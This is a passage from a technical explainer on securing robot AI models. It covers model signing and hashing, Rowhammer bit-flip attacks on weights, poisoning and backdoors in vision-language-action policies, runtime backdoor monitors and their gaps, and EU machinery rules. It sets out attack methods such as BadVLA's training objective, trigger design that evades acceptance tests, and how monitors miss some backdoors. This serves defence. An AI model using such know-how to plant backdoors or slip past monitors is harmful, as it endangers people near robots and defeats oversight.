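A signature on this record proves who made the statement, but an outsider still has to trust the manufacturer's conversion or repeat it. Repeating it is easier if the converter always rounds the same way. For the software that Liu and Tsai tested, one compiler setting made the rounding consistent on both types of processor, and the model's prediction error rose by 0.06%, within the measurement's uncertainty.

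A bill of materials for AI lists what a model was built from, such as the base model, training datasets and software libraries. If someone discovers that a base model was poisoned, the manufacturer can search these lists to find the affected robots. Anyone can write such a list, so it needs a signature and a reference to the exact model. CoSAI suggests computing one root digest for the whole manifest, which other documents can cite. A bill of materials that cites this digest has to stay outside the signed folder, because adding it would change the digest.

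### Thresholds, class lists and image settings

An attacker may not need to touch the weights at all, as these changes to the invented person detector show:

| File | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detection thresholds | Minimum confidence for a person raised from 0.5 to 0.95 | The robot ignores a person detected with a confidence of 0.8 |
| Class list | "Person" and "pallet" swapped | The robot treats people as pallets |
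| Image settings | Brightness divided by 25 instead of 255 | The network receives values ten times too large and its output becomes unreliable |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that altered the templates around language models. Signing only the weights did not stop it. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at the time of use would prevent it, but according to the study, this is rare on open model websites, where people treat templates and configuration files as editable.

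Integrators may have good reasons to edit a threshold too. In a dimly lit warehouse, for example, the network may detect people with less confidence, so a lower threshold would catch more of them. With the split used for ABB's motion parameters, the manufacturer could permit values from 0.3 to 0.5. The integrator could then make the robot more cautious than the manufacturer's default of 0.5, but not less.

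### Files that run code when loaded

Some model files can run commands as soon as a program loads them. Pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include a call to almost any function. Someone who alters an unsigned pickle file can therefore take over the program that loads it, before the model processes any input.

Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, stores only a short header and the model's weights as numbers. The header lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of weights, so the loader has nothing to execute. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, and the format doesn't protect against harmful weights. The code that connects the network's layers is stored separately and needs its own signature.

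The robot should compute the digests before it loads any model file, since hashing treats the contents as plain bytes. A pickle file with a valid signature can still be unsafe if an intruder compromised the training computer before the file was signed. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule users can enforce alongside the signature check.

Such a ban may not be enough for the deployed model. A file compiled for a robot's accelerator usually contains both weights and program code for that chip, so the manufacturer should protect it as strictly as firmware.

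### Hashing 14 GB

A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB. At 1 GB per second, hashing it takes about 14 seconds. That delay is tolerable for a robot that starts once per shift but annoying for one that restarts after every battery change. Quantising the weights to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 3.5 GB and the hashing time to about 3.5 seconds.

The signing tool can also split large files into 1 GB shards and compute a digest for each. Four processor cores could then check the 14 shards in about 4 seconds, if the disk can be read at 4 GB per second.

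Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose moving the hashing to the graphics processor that runs the network. They give a time of under a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1 TB per second. That is roughly the speed at which they say such processors can read their memory, so a robot maker should measure the hashing speed on its own chip before relying on the figure.

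If the robot hashes a file on disk and then reads it again to load it, an intruder can swap the file in between. It is safer to read the file into memory once, hash that copy and use it only if the digest matches.

A hash tree, like the one that protects a verified file system, lets the robot check each block as it reads it. A 14 GB file has about 3.4 million blocks of 4 KiB. With 128 digests per block, the first level of the tree needs 26,703 blocks, the second 209, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The tree adds about 110 MB, or 0.8%, to the file. Checking one block takes five hash calculations, or about 20 microseconds at 1 GB per second. Keeping the upper levels in memory reduces the number of calculations.

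The tree does little to shorten start-up for a typical person detector, because each image passes through every layer and the robot has to read nearly all the weights before it can detect anyone. It helps more when the robot needs only one of several networks in a large file. It also helps when memory is short and the operating system keeps rereading weights from disk, because the robot checks each block again as it arrives. With a single digest for the whole file, the robot would have to hash all 14 GB again to get the same protection.

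The manufacturer could put the model inside the robot's verified file system, which already has a hash tree. This ties the model to one firmware version without a separate note, but every new model then requires a system update. Neither signing the model nor putting it in the verified file system detects a bit that flips in memory after the robot has loaded the weights.

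## Weights changed in memory by bit flips

A robot's working memory holds each bit as a small electric charge. A failing chip or a stray particle can turn a 0 into a 1, and the network then computes with the wrong weight until the robot restarts, which may be weeks later. Attackers can also cause these flips.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction:

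weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The weight 0.75 equals 2⁻¹ × 1.5, so its exponent is 14 and its fraction is 512. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 1000000001 | 0.7505 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
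| Sign | 1 01110 1000000000 | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 1000000000 | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11110 1000000000 | 49,152 |

In FP16, the highest exponent bit counts for 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This bit is nearly always 0 in a trained network because most weights are smaller than 1. Flipping it turns a weight of 0.75 into 49,152, which can affect the layer's output more than thousands of normal weights combined. BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies the weight by about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

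Quantised weights are less fragile. With a scale of 0.01, an 8-bit model stores 0.75 as the whole number 75. Flipping the highest bit turns this into −53, or a weight of −0.53, which is wrong but no larger than the weights around it.

### From image classifiers to graphics memory

*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) showed that quantised image classifiers still fail if an attacker flips carefully chosen bits. The attack estimates which bits in each layer would increase the network's error most, tries flipping them, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats the search. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that it took 11 to 17 chosen flips to make these models fail, while hundreds of random flips had little effect.

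A year later, *DeepHammer* (2020) carried out the attack on real memory chips using Rowhammer, in which a program opens one row of memory cells many thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second to drain charge from neighbouring rows. Only some cells are weak enough to flip, so the attacker first maps them and then targets only weight bits that can be matched to one.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They hammered four of its memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. They used four of these bits to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, shifting the model in memory up to 50 times so that the flip hit different weights. Two of the bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of a weight, and one flip cut the accuracy of the best classifier from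 80% to under 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction part of a weight and had almost no effect. Two other NVIDIA cards showed no flips.

A bit flip can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and this is harder to notice than a broken model. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this with a single flip. They picked a weight in the last layer of a 32-bit classifier and flipped a lower exponent bit. This changes the weight from 0.75 to 1.5, for instance, which is too small a change to disrupt the classification of normal images. For the trigger, they computed a faint image pattern that raises the input to this weight, for example from 0.1 to 10, so that the weight adds 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen class. On average the trigger worked 99.6% of the time and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.06%.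 *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the method to quantised models.

### Robot policies that fail after three flips

Unlike a classifier's mistakes on separate images, a robot policy's mistakes add up, because each movement changes what the camera records next. Gao and colleagues tested bit flips on OpenVLA, a policy that follows written instructions and has about seven billion weights. With 8-bit weights, a simulated arm completed 88% of its tasks before any flips. After 300 random flips it still completed 80%, but after three chosen flips it completed none of 50. On the longest tasks, one chosen flip had the same effect.

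Two other policies, π0 and π0.5, needed about 100 to 300 chosen flips. Both start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps, but the experiments do not establish that this refinement is what protects them. The researchers also tested a version of π0.5 on a real six-joint arm that puts a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the policy's normal weights, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips and 0 of 20 with 100 chosen ones. The researchers made the flips in software, so the test is good evidence of how flips affect an arm, but not that anyone could cause them in its memory.

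Gao and colleagues also tried to add a trigger, but failed because the robot stopped working even when the trigger was absent. Three months later, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a successful attack in simulation using 68 bit flips. Sixty of them make one channel of the network respond to a red mug, and the other eight amplify that response until it disrupts the robot's movement. Two policies completed at most 10% of their tasks with the mug in view. Their success rates fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points without it, so an acceptance test without a red mug would not have detected the change.

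For ordinary memory faults, the more relevant result is the control experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 random bits and the success rate fell from 97.5% to zero. A difference in number format probably explains why 300 random flips were harmless in the other study. Zhao and colleagues used BF16 weights, in which one bit in 16 is the highest exponent bit. The chance that 68 random flips all miss those bits is (15/16)⁶⁸, or about 1%.

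### What the attacker needs

| Attack | Access needed | On a robot |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A program on the same graphics processor; error correction switched off | Plausible if the robot, or a server that runs its model, also runs other people's programs |
| Single-flip backdoor | A program on the same machine; the model's weights; a way to show the trigger | As above; the weights of many models are public |
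| Three flips in OpenVLA | A program sharing the model's memory; the weights; no effective error correction | As above |
| Red-mug backdoor | The weights; 68 exact flips; a mug in view | Very unlikely through Rowhammer |

The last row follows from how rare weak cells are. *ROBBIN* (2026) reports that 0.05% of cells, or 1 in 2,000, are weak. An attacker can move data around only in whole pages, typically 4 KiB. To flip one chosen bit, they need a page with a weak cell in exactly the right position, so they must search about 2,000 pages, or 8 MB. For two chosen bits in the same page, they need about four million pages, or 16 GB. The 60 flips needed to recognise the mug all lie among 8,705 neighbouring weights, which normally fill five or six pages, so at least one page would need ten matching cells, and no attacker will find such a page. The hammering also flips other weak cells nearby, which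 may wreck the model before the backdoor is of any use.

Three flips scattered across a large layer are far more feasible. However, most robots run only their manufacturer's software, so an attacker first has to break in. Someone who gains full privileges, as the researchers did on Unitree's robots, can make all 68 changes by overwriting the weights in memory directly. Rowhammer is useful mainly to an intruder with fewer privileges, such as the developer of a third-party app. It is also unclear how well the graphics-card results carry over to robots. NVIDIA's Jetson modules use LPDDR memory, the kind found in phones, and earlier researchers have caused flips in phone memory too.

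*FATCAT* (2026) describes an attack that needs no software access. An electromagnetic pulse during start-up can corrupt the weights on a robot's embedded computer, and the robot may then behave dangerously until someone shuts it down. The attacker must get equipment close to the chip, which is difficult in a locked factory but easier with a robot that works in public or is sent out for repair.

### Error-correcting memory

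Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. For example, it could arrange four data bits in a square and add a parity bit for each row and column to record whether that row or column has an odd or even number of 1s.

A simple error-correcting memory can arrange four data bits in two rows and two columns, with a parity bit for each row and column. If one data bit flips, one row and one column no longer match their parity bits, and the wrong bit is where they cross. If two bits flip, two rows or two columns don't match, so the memory detects an error but cannot locate it. If three bits flip, only one row and one column don't match, and they cross at the one bit that was still right. The memory then flips that bit too and reports the error as corrected, although all four bits are now wrong.

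The ECC on NVIDIA's workstation cards has the same limits for each block of 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000 it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. It would have stopped their 2025 attack, which caused only single flips. It also corrects most random faults, which is its purpose.

Stronger hammering can defeat error-correcting code (ECC). In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. Across four GPU models, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips within single blocks. With ECC on, an A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which made the card unusable until a reset. They also used such errors to take over the host computer. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, passes on NVIDIA's advice to switch ECC on but not to treat it as complete protection.

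A robot should stop when it detects an uncorrectable memory error. A single error may be a random fault, but a rising count of corrected errors points to a failing chip or an attack, so the robot should report the count to its owner. Many small accelerators have no ECC, according to *FATCAT*, and a concentrated pulse can flip more neighbouring bits than ECC can handle.

### Checksums over groups of weights

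A program can also check the weights while the network runs. *RADAR* (2021) divides them into groups and compares a two-bit checksum of each group with a stored value. It caught more than 95% of flips on average and, in a hardware simulation, made each calculation less than 2% longer. Its designers tuned it to the flips that the 2019 search selects, so it may detect fewer random faults or flips chosen by a different search. After an attack had cut a classifier's accuracy to 0.18%, the method restored it to just above 60%. That accuracy might be enough for sorting photographs, but a robot should stop and reload the signed file.

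*SANAI* (2026) stores its check bits in the lowest bit of each weight, which saves memory. One of its two designs detects every single flip, but the other misses any flip of the sign bit, because that flip moves the weight by exactly 128 steps and leaves the parity unchanged. This gap is serious because 96 of the 100 flips that disabled the real arm were sign-bit flips.

Protecting only the most sensitive weights takes fewer resources than protecting all of them. Gao and colleagues placed one early layer of OpenVLA, 3.1% of its weights, where the attacker could not change it. After 100 chosen bit flips in the other weights, the arm still completed 60% of its tasks. The same approach failed on π0 even with 14% of its movement-generating part protected. A parity byte for every eight bytes of a seven-billion-weight model would cover all the weights but take up about 0.9 GB.

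### Repeated hashing and the detection delay

*FATCAT* recommends periodically recomputing a digest of the weights and comparing it with one in secure storage. The check takes time, but it catches any lasting change, whether from a random fault, Rowhammer or an intruder who writes to memory, as long as the intruder cannot also alter the checking program.

If the weights take up 7 GB and the robot can hash 2 GB per second, one pass takes 3.5 seconds. If a bit flips just after the checker has read it, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 5.25 metres before the checker reads that bit again and the robot can start to brake. The average is half that. These figures assume a separate digest for each small block. With one digest for the whole model, a flip near the beginning of the file can go unnoticed for almost two passes, during which the robot travels almost 10.5 metres.

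The robot could shorten the delay by checking the most sensitive 5% of the weights continuously and the rest more slowly. Each pass over the sensitive weights would take 0.175 seconds, during which the robot travels 26 cm. Driving more slowly would reduce the distance travelled during the delay. Hashing on the graphics processor, as Spoczynski and Melara propose, would take about 7 milliseconds if it reaches the speed they give, but it would compete with the network for memory access.

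### Running the network twice, and checking its output

Safety controllers compare the outputs of two processors, and a robot can do the same with two copies of a network. The copies need separate memory, because two runs with the same corrupted weight produce the same wrong answer. Running two copies roughly doubles the computing and memory required. The comparison catches a random fault as soon as the outputs differ, and an attacker would have to make matching changes to both copies to avoid detection. The comparison has to tolerate small rounding differences, and both copies of a policy like π0 must start from the same random noise.

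A range check on the output takes almost no computation. The robot rejects a command that is not a valid number, exceeds a speed limit or jumps too far from the previous one. This catches many of the absurd values caused by a flipped exponent bit, including flips from random faults, but it misses wrong commands that look normal. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, three chosen flips inverted the gripper command in 99% of steps and barely changed the arm's movement. A range check would accept the inverted command because "open" and "close" are both valid, even though opening at the wrong time drops the load.

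### When the model performs a safety function

A range check cannot reveal that a corrupted person detector is missing people, because "nobody there" is also the correct output for an empty aisle. The robot can test for this by running a stored picture of a person through the network every second and stopping if the network misses the person. This test quickly finds gross damage from random faults, but it does not find a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a trigger.

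Random flips also count towards the failure rate that functional safety standards limit. If a model's weights, stored in BF16 without ECC, had one flip every 10,000 hours (an invented rate), one flip in 16 would hit the highest exponent bit, which gives 6.25 such flips per million hours. Performance level d permits fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so the designer would have to show that the robot detects most of these flips in time. ECC corrects nearly all random flips, since two rarely hit the same 16 bytes. Eight-bit weights help too, but the finding that 300 random flips left average task success almost unchanged does not rule out a single flip that makes the robot miss a person.

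A check is in time only if it finishes before the robot reaches someone. If a cart relies on its cameras to stop for a person three metres away, a check during which it travels 5.25 metres cannot be its main protection. A laser scanner connected to a separate safety controller can stop the cart even if the weights have changed, and slow hashing is then good enough for the rest of the robot's work. Where only a camera can detect the hazard, such as someone leaning over the cart above the scanner's beam, the manufacturer should use a small, dedicated detector instead of the 7 GB policy. At the same hashing speed, rechecking a 50 MB detector takes 25 milliseconds, during which the cart moves less than 4 cm, and the detector is small enough to run two copies.

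## Robot policies that were corrupted before they were signed

A signature shows who approved a model, but not whether it behaves well. If somebody corrupted the weights during training, hashing them later only confirms that they haven't changed since the manufacturer signed them.

The best-studied corruption of this kind is a backdoor. It goes back to BadNets, a 2017 study of image classifiers by Gu and colleagues. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security firm VicOne, describes one of its examples, in which a subtle pattern made the network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Without the pattern, the network worked normally. (A printed patch or a cleverly worded instruction can also mislead a model that nobody has altered, but that is deception rather than tampering.)

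### How a backdoor gets into a robot policy

Most of the robot policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which work from camera images and a written instruction. They include OpenVLA and π0.5, which were also targets of the bit-flip attacks.

These models learn from demonstrations, recordings in which a person steers the arm through a task. An attacker who can contribute recordings could place a mug in view and record the wrong movement. Training reduces the error over all the examples, so the network learns to move correctly without the mug and wrongly with it. Security researchers call this data poisoning, a threat that the EU's AI Act also names. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues poisoned demonstrations this way with ordinary objects in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's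 starting pose as the trigger instead of an object, which is harder to spot because the camera images contain nothing unusual.

Many robot makers download a base model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training with recordings from their own robot. The base model may already contain a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack called INFUSE, which hides the backdoor only in the parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes.

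A robot maker may also pay another company to do the fine-tuning. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that this company is the attacker and controls the training program as well as the data. The attack first retrains the part of the model that processes images, by minimising

average of ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² − α × average of ‖f(x with trigger) − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that this part computes from an image x, f₀(x) is the list that the original model computed, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the network working as before on normal images. Because the second term is subtracted, training pushes the network to compute something very different when the trigger is in view. This training reduced the similarity between the lists for an image with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

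The attacker then freezes the image-processing part of the model and trains the rest on clean data alone. The rest never learns how to respond to the unusual values that a trigger produces, so the arm moves incorrectly when a trigger appears. Someone who inspected only the data from this second stage would find nothing wrong.

### How well the attacks work

*BadVLA*'s main tests used OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of manipulation tasks. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the attack on a real arm and repeated INFUSE in the simulator, after fine-tuning on clean data.

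| Attack | Tested on | Trigger | Tasks completed without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | OpenVLA, simulator | Block of pixels | 95–97% | 0% |
| BadVLA | OpenVLA, simulator | Red mug | 95–100% | 0–5% |
| BadVLA, repeated by Fu and colleagues | π0.5, real six-joint arm, two tasks | Purple block | 17 of 30 and 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 on each |
| INFUSE, repeated by Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulator | Visual trigger | 93–98% | 0% |

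Studies disagree on how well backdoors survive fine-tuning. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor still worked 91 to 98% of the time on average after retraining on other tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* reports that, after fine-tuning on clean data, BadVLA succeeded 32% of the time in LIBERO and 37% on real robots, compared with 95% and 80% for INFUSE. BadVLA's backdoor is in the part of the model that processes images, so its survival probably depends on how much the retraining changes that part. Either way, a robot maker cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

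The attacks don't work equally well on every policy. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tried earlier attacks on SmolVLA, a much smaller model. BadVLA succeeded on 38% of the recorded frames from one task and 82% from another, while SilentDrift failed completely. These results don't show which attack is stronger, because BadVLA poisoned 20% of the demonstrations and SilentDrift only 2%.

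BadVLA makes the robot fail at its task, usually by drifting off course. Other backdoors give the attacker more control. The one in *AttackVLA* (2025) is meant to make the robot perform a long sequence of movements the attacker chose.

### The knife demonstration at IROS 2026

In October 2026, news reports described a hacked robot that attacked a hand with a knife in a test presented at the robotics conference IROS. The researchers had tampered with the robot's model. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) attacked a planner, a language model that turns a request into a list of steps for the robot. The attack left the language model unchanged and corrupted a small add-on, a set of learned numbers placed in front of each request to adapt the model to household tasks. A signature covering only the language model would therefore have stayed valid.

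They trained the add-on on data that included poisoned examples. When a request to serve an apple also contained the invented word "herical", the planner had the robot put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. The robot was a Universal Robots UR5e arm on a wheeled base, although Koetsier (2026) calls it a humanoid in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*.

The attack's success rate of nearly 100% was measured on plans written by seven language models. For the physical arm, Al Nahian and colleagues show only that it can carry out such a plan. An attacker would also have to get the trigger word into a request, which is easy if the robot takes instructions from the public and harder if its instructions come from a locked control room.

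### Why acceptance tests miss a rare trigger

Acceptance tests measure how often a robot succeeds under expected conditions. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one of every 5,000 work cycles. A 500-cycle test has about a 10% chance of including it at least once (1 − (4,999/5,000)⁵⁰⁰). A robot that works 1,000 cycles a day will meet it about every five days.

Even if the trigger appears during the test, the testers may not notice its effect. A policy that normally succeeds 95% of the time fails about 25 times in 500 cycles, so one more failure looks like chance. BadVLA's gradual drift makes the effect even harder to notice, because the arm starts correctly and then misses its grasp, as it might under an uncorrupted but imperfect policy.

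An attacker can also choose a trigger that the test will never contain. Testers usually start the arm from the same home position, so a backdoor triggered by a different starting pose would not activate. Some backdoors activate only when several conditions occur together. If two independent conditions each occur in one cycle in 1,000, both occur in one cycle in a million. Syeda and Elmahallawy built backdoors that require several conditions and that a word in the instruction can switch off.

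Better tests vary the objects, starting poses and wording, and testers should investigate strange failures individually instead of only counting them. Comparing the policy with an earlier model also helps. On the real arm that Fu and colleagues used, the clean policy put strawberries in a bowl in 26 of 30 attempts, while the backdoored one succeeded in only 17 when no trigger was present. An unexplained drop of that size is a good reason to withhold a signature. But on the other task, the clean policy succeeded 30 times and the backdoored one 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

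### Records of data and training

A signed training record lists the digest of every demonstration, who recorded it and on which robot, the digest and source of the base model, and the version and settings of the training program. The person or computer that performs each step signs it. If someone swaps the dataset between collection and training, the digests no longer match.

A record of who contributed each demonstration cannot show that the demonstration is harmless. A contributor who places a mug on the table and records the wrong movement can truthfully sign the recording as their own. Like a bill of materials, the record becomes useful once somebody discovers the problem. If 40 of 4,000 demonstrations came from that contributor, the manufacturer can remove them and retrain the affected models. Retraining has to start from a version that predates the poisoned data, because further training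 on clean data may leave the backdoor in place.

In a controlled training environment, the manufacturer trains on its own isolated computers, a second person approves each change to the program or the data, and nobody can replace the finished weights by hand. This would stop the BadVLA attack, which needs control of the training program, if the base model is clean. Poisoned demonstrations or a backdoored download could still enter through the approved route.

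A person also has to review the data. A reviewer may notice the same unusual object in several recordings that end strangely, but is unlikely to notice a starting pose that differs by a few degrees. If there are thousands of recordings, the manufacturer could have the reviewer watch those whose movements differ most from others with the same instruction.

The case for these measures is that they reduce the number of people who could plant a backdoor and make it possible to trace one afterwards. None of them has a detection rate that a manufacturer could quote.

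### Searching for the trigger

A manufacturer can search for a backdoor by looking for a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output. There are too many possible patterns to try them all. BadVLA still had some effect with a trigger covering 1% of the image, or about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10¹⁵⁰ patterns. Search programs therefore start with a random pattern and repeatedly adjust it in whatever direction changes the output most. They don't have to find the exact trigger, since BadVLA's backdoor also responded to triggers of other sizes and in other places.

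The search is harder for a robot policy than for a classifier, which has a fixed list of possible wrong answers. A policy can go wrong in countless ways, and many unusual movements are correct in some situation. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that their several independent triggers would make such searches even less effective, but they didn't test this.

Simple image processing does not help. *BadVLA* reports average attack success of at least 94% even with heavy image compression or added noise, and Fu and colleagues found the same. They also tried to repair the model by resetting part of its weights. This reduced INFUSE's effect from 100% to 21% on one set of tasks but only to 99% on another, and it hardly affected BadVLA.

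### Watching the model while it runs

A monitor can detect a trigger while the robot is running by checking for its effects inside the network. TrustVLA, designed by Fu and colleagues, measures how uncertainty is distributed across the image and through the network's layers. When the pattern looks abnormal, it searches for a small area of the image responsible and paints over it. In the simulator, it caught 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA's trigger and all 2,000 with INFUSE's, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. On the real arm, painting over the purple block raised successes from 1 in 30 to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on the other.

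*TMT* (2026) presents a rival monitor and tests both monitors on tasks that were not in the data used to set them up. The tests cover BadVLA and two other backdoors. GoBA, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, redirects the robot to a goal the attacker chooses. DropVLA makes the robot open its gripper when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image.

| Backdoor | TrustVLA: triggered runs caught | TrustVLA: false alarms | TMT: triggered runs caught | TMT: false alarms |
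|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 18% | 51% | 83% | 9% |
| DropVLA | 0.4% | 0.4% | 74% | 0% |

TrustVLA's near-perfect results evidently do not extend to backdoors it was not designed for. Fu and colleagues limit their claims to visual triggers that occupy a small area, but GoBA's trigger is a visible object and still mostly went undetected.

TMT's own figures need similar caution. After a triggered run on a familiar task, one half of the monitor chooses which layer of the network to watch. Without that half, the monitor caught only 15% of DropVLA runs on new tasks. The complete monitor raised the alarm, on average, nearly six decisions after the trigger appeared, by which time the gripper may have dropped its load. On a real arm, it caught every GoBA run without a false alarm, but so did RND, a much older anomaly-detection method, so this test is little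 help in deciding which is better.

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor by retraining the model to make the same movement with and without the trigger. This raised the success rate with the trigger present from almost zero to about 92–95%. The method needs examples of the trigger, so it can only repair a backdoor that somebody has already found.

### Comparison with a second model

Running two copies of a network and comparing their outputs can reveal a bit flip, but not a backdoor that was in the model before it was copied, because both copies contain it. To reveal a backdoor, the second model has to be trained on different data and from a different base model.

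Comparing two models' outputs works best when there is one right answer. If only one of two person detectors finds somebody in the aisle, the robot can slow down. But two good policies may reach around opposite sides of a box, so a monitor that stopped the arm at every difference would often stop it needlessly. A looser comparison would miss small harmful differences.

Plans written in words are easier to check than movements. A separate, trusted model, or even a short list of forbidden combinations, could reject a step that applies the action "cut" to a hand. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest using such a model as a defence but have not tested it against their attack. The check would not work on a VLA that sends joint movements directly, because those movements do not identify what the robot is about to cut.

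### Can a safety controller make a backdoor harmless?

The strongest reply to these concerns is that a manufacturer needn't trust the policy. If an independent safety controller limits what the arm can do, a backdoor can only cause movements that the manufacturer has already judged safe. These limits would work even if nobody had found the trigger or knew that backdoors exist, and they would also cover accidental errors in the policy.

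The argument holds for speed, because a safety controller can enforce a limit whatever speed the policy commands. Suppose a backdoored policy commands an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg to move at 2 m/s next to a person. The arm's kinetic energy would be ½ × 10 × 2², or 20 joules. A safety controller that enforces a limit of 0.25 m/s cuts this to about 0.3 joules. Limits on contact force work the same way, as long as the controller has its own sensors.

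Keeping people and robots apart also protects people from a corrupted policy. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s and the arm takes half a second to stop, the safety controller must order the stop before the gap between them falls below 0.8 metres plus the distance the arm moves while stopping. This calculation does not use the policy's output. All of this assumes that nobody has altered the safety controller.

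The argument fails when a permitted movement can cause an injury. Suppose the controller allows a contact force of 50 newtons. A soft gripper pad of 10 cm² would apply that force at 5 newtons per square centimetre, which a person would feel as a push. A knife edge 20 mm long and 0.02 mm wide would apply it at 2,500 times that pressure. The arm in the knife demonstration could have cut a real hand while moving slowly, pressing gently and staying well inside its permitted zone.

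Opening the gripper is also a normal command, so the safety controller would not stop a backdoor from opening it while the arm holds a knife or a heavy part above somebody's foot. In another of Al Nahian and colleagues' examples, the planner's steps were to put a cat on a stove and switch the stove on, which limits on speed and force would not prevent.

The manufacturer can deal with some of these cases by setting the arm's limits according to the tool it holds. A sensor in the tool holder, wired to the safety controller, detects when the arm has picked up a knife, and the controller stops the arm whenever anyone is within reach. The controller must not rely on the policy for this information. A blade guard or a gripper that stays closed when it loses power also helps. But a kitchen robot that has to cut food beside a person cannot do its job if it stops whenever someone is near, so the manufacturer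 may have to leave the knife out of the robot's permitted tools.

The reply also fails when a learned detector is itself the safety function. Suppose a neural network uses camera images to tell the safety controller whether anyone is near, and a backdoor makes the network miss people who wear a certain badge. The controller still enforces its speed limits correctly, but it allows full speed beside a person because the network has reported that nobody is there. *Trigger-Aware Prompt Tuning (TrAP)*, accepted at the AI conference AAAI 2026, describes backdoors in object detectors that find whatever a written prompt names, so backdoors threaten detectors as well as policies.

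If a laser scanner cannot cover the hazard, the manufacturer could use two detectors trained by separate teams on separate data, and slow the robot if either one detects a person. An attacker would then have to plant the same trigger in both. The robot would also slow down unnecessarily more often, because it would respond to false alarms from both detectors.

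## What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a manufacturer that sells a robot in the EU to show that it has protected the robot against tampering. The regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Industry groups asked for more time to meet its security rules, but the European Commission replied in April 2026 that it foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

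The regulation covers machines that are new to the EU market. A MiR100 that a Spanish warehouse bought in 2019 does not have to comply, but one imported second-hand from the United States in 2027 does.

A robot arm sold without a specific application usually counts as partly completed machinery. The integrator who adds a gripper and sets the arm up for a task becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine and is legally responsible for all of it, including software that somebody else wrote. The arm's maker must still meet the requirements relevant to the arm and document how it did so.

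The essential health and safety requirements in Annex III include section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, and section 1.2.1, on control systems. These requirements apply only where a hazard exists. According to the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce the law, manufacturers need only take proportionate measures to protect the machine's safety. The altered gain that made ABB's arm stray by 2 mm would probably breach neither section if it only produced bad welds.

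### Connections and ports

Under section 1.1.9, connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The device could be a technician's laptop, an owner's phone or a fleet server. The clause has no qualifier such as "adequately". The MiR100 of 2019 would almost certainly have failed this requirement, because anyone who joined its Wi-Fi hotspot could load a safety program that ignored people.

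The section also covers hardware that gives access to critical software, such as network sockets, USB ports and wireless modules. The manufacturer must protect this hardware adequately against accidental and intentional corruption, and the robot must collect evidence of any intervention in the hardware, legitimate or not. The unprotected USB port on Unitree's Go2 is an example of the hardware this clause is meant to protect. A manufacturer could lock the port's service mode and log each use.

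Logging is harder when the robot is off, because no program is running to write the entry. A switch with its own battery can record that somebody opened the casing. A numbered seal over a screw is cheaper, but it may not count as evidence that the robot itself collects.

### Which files count as critical

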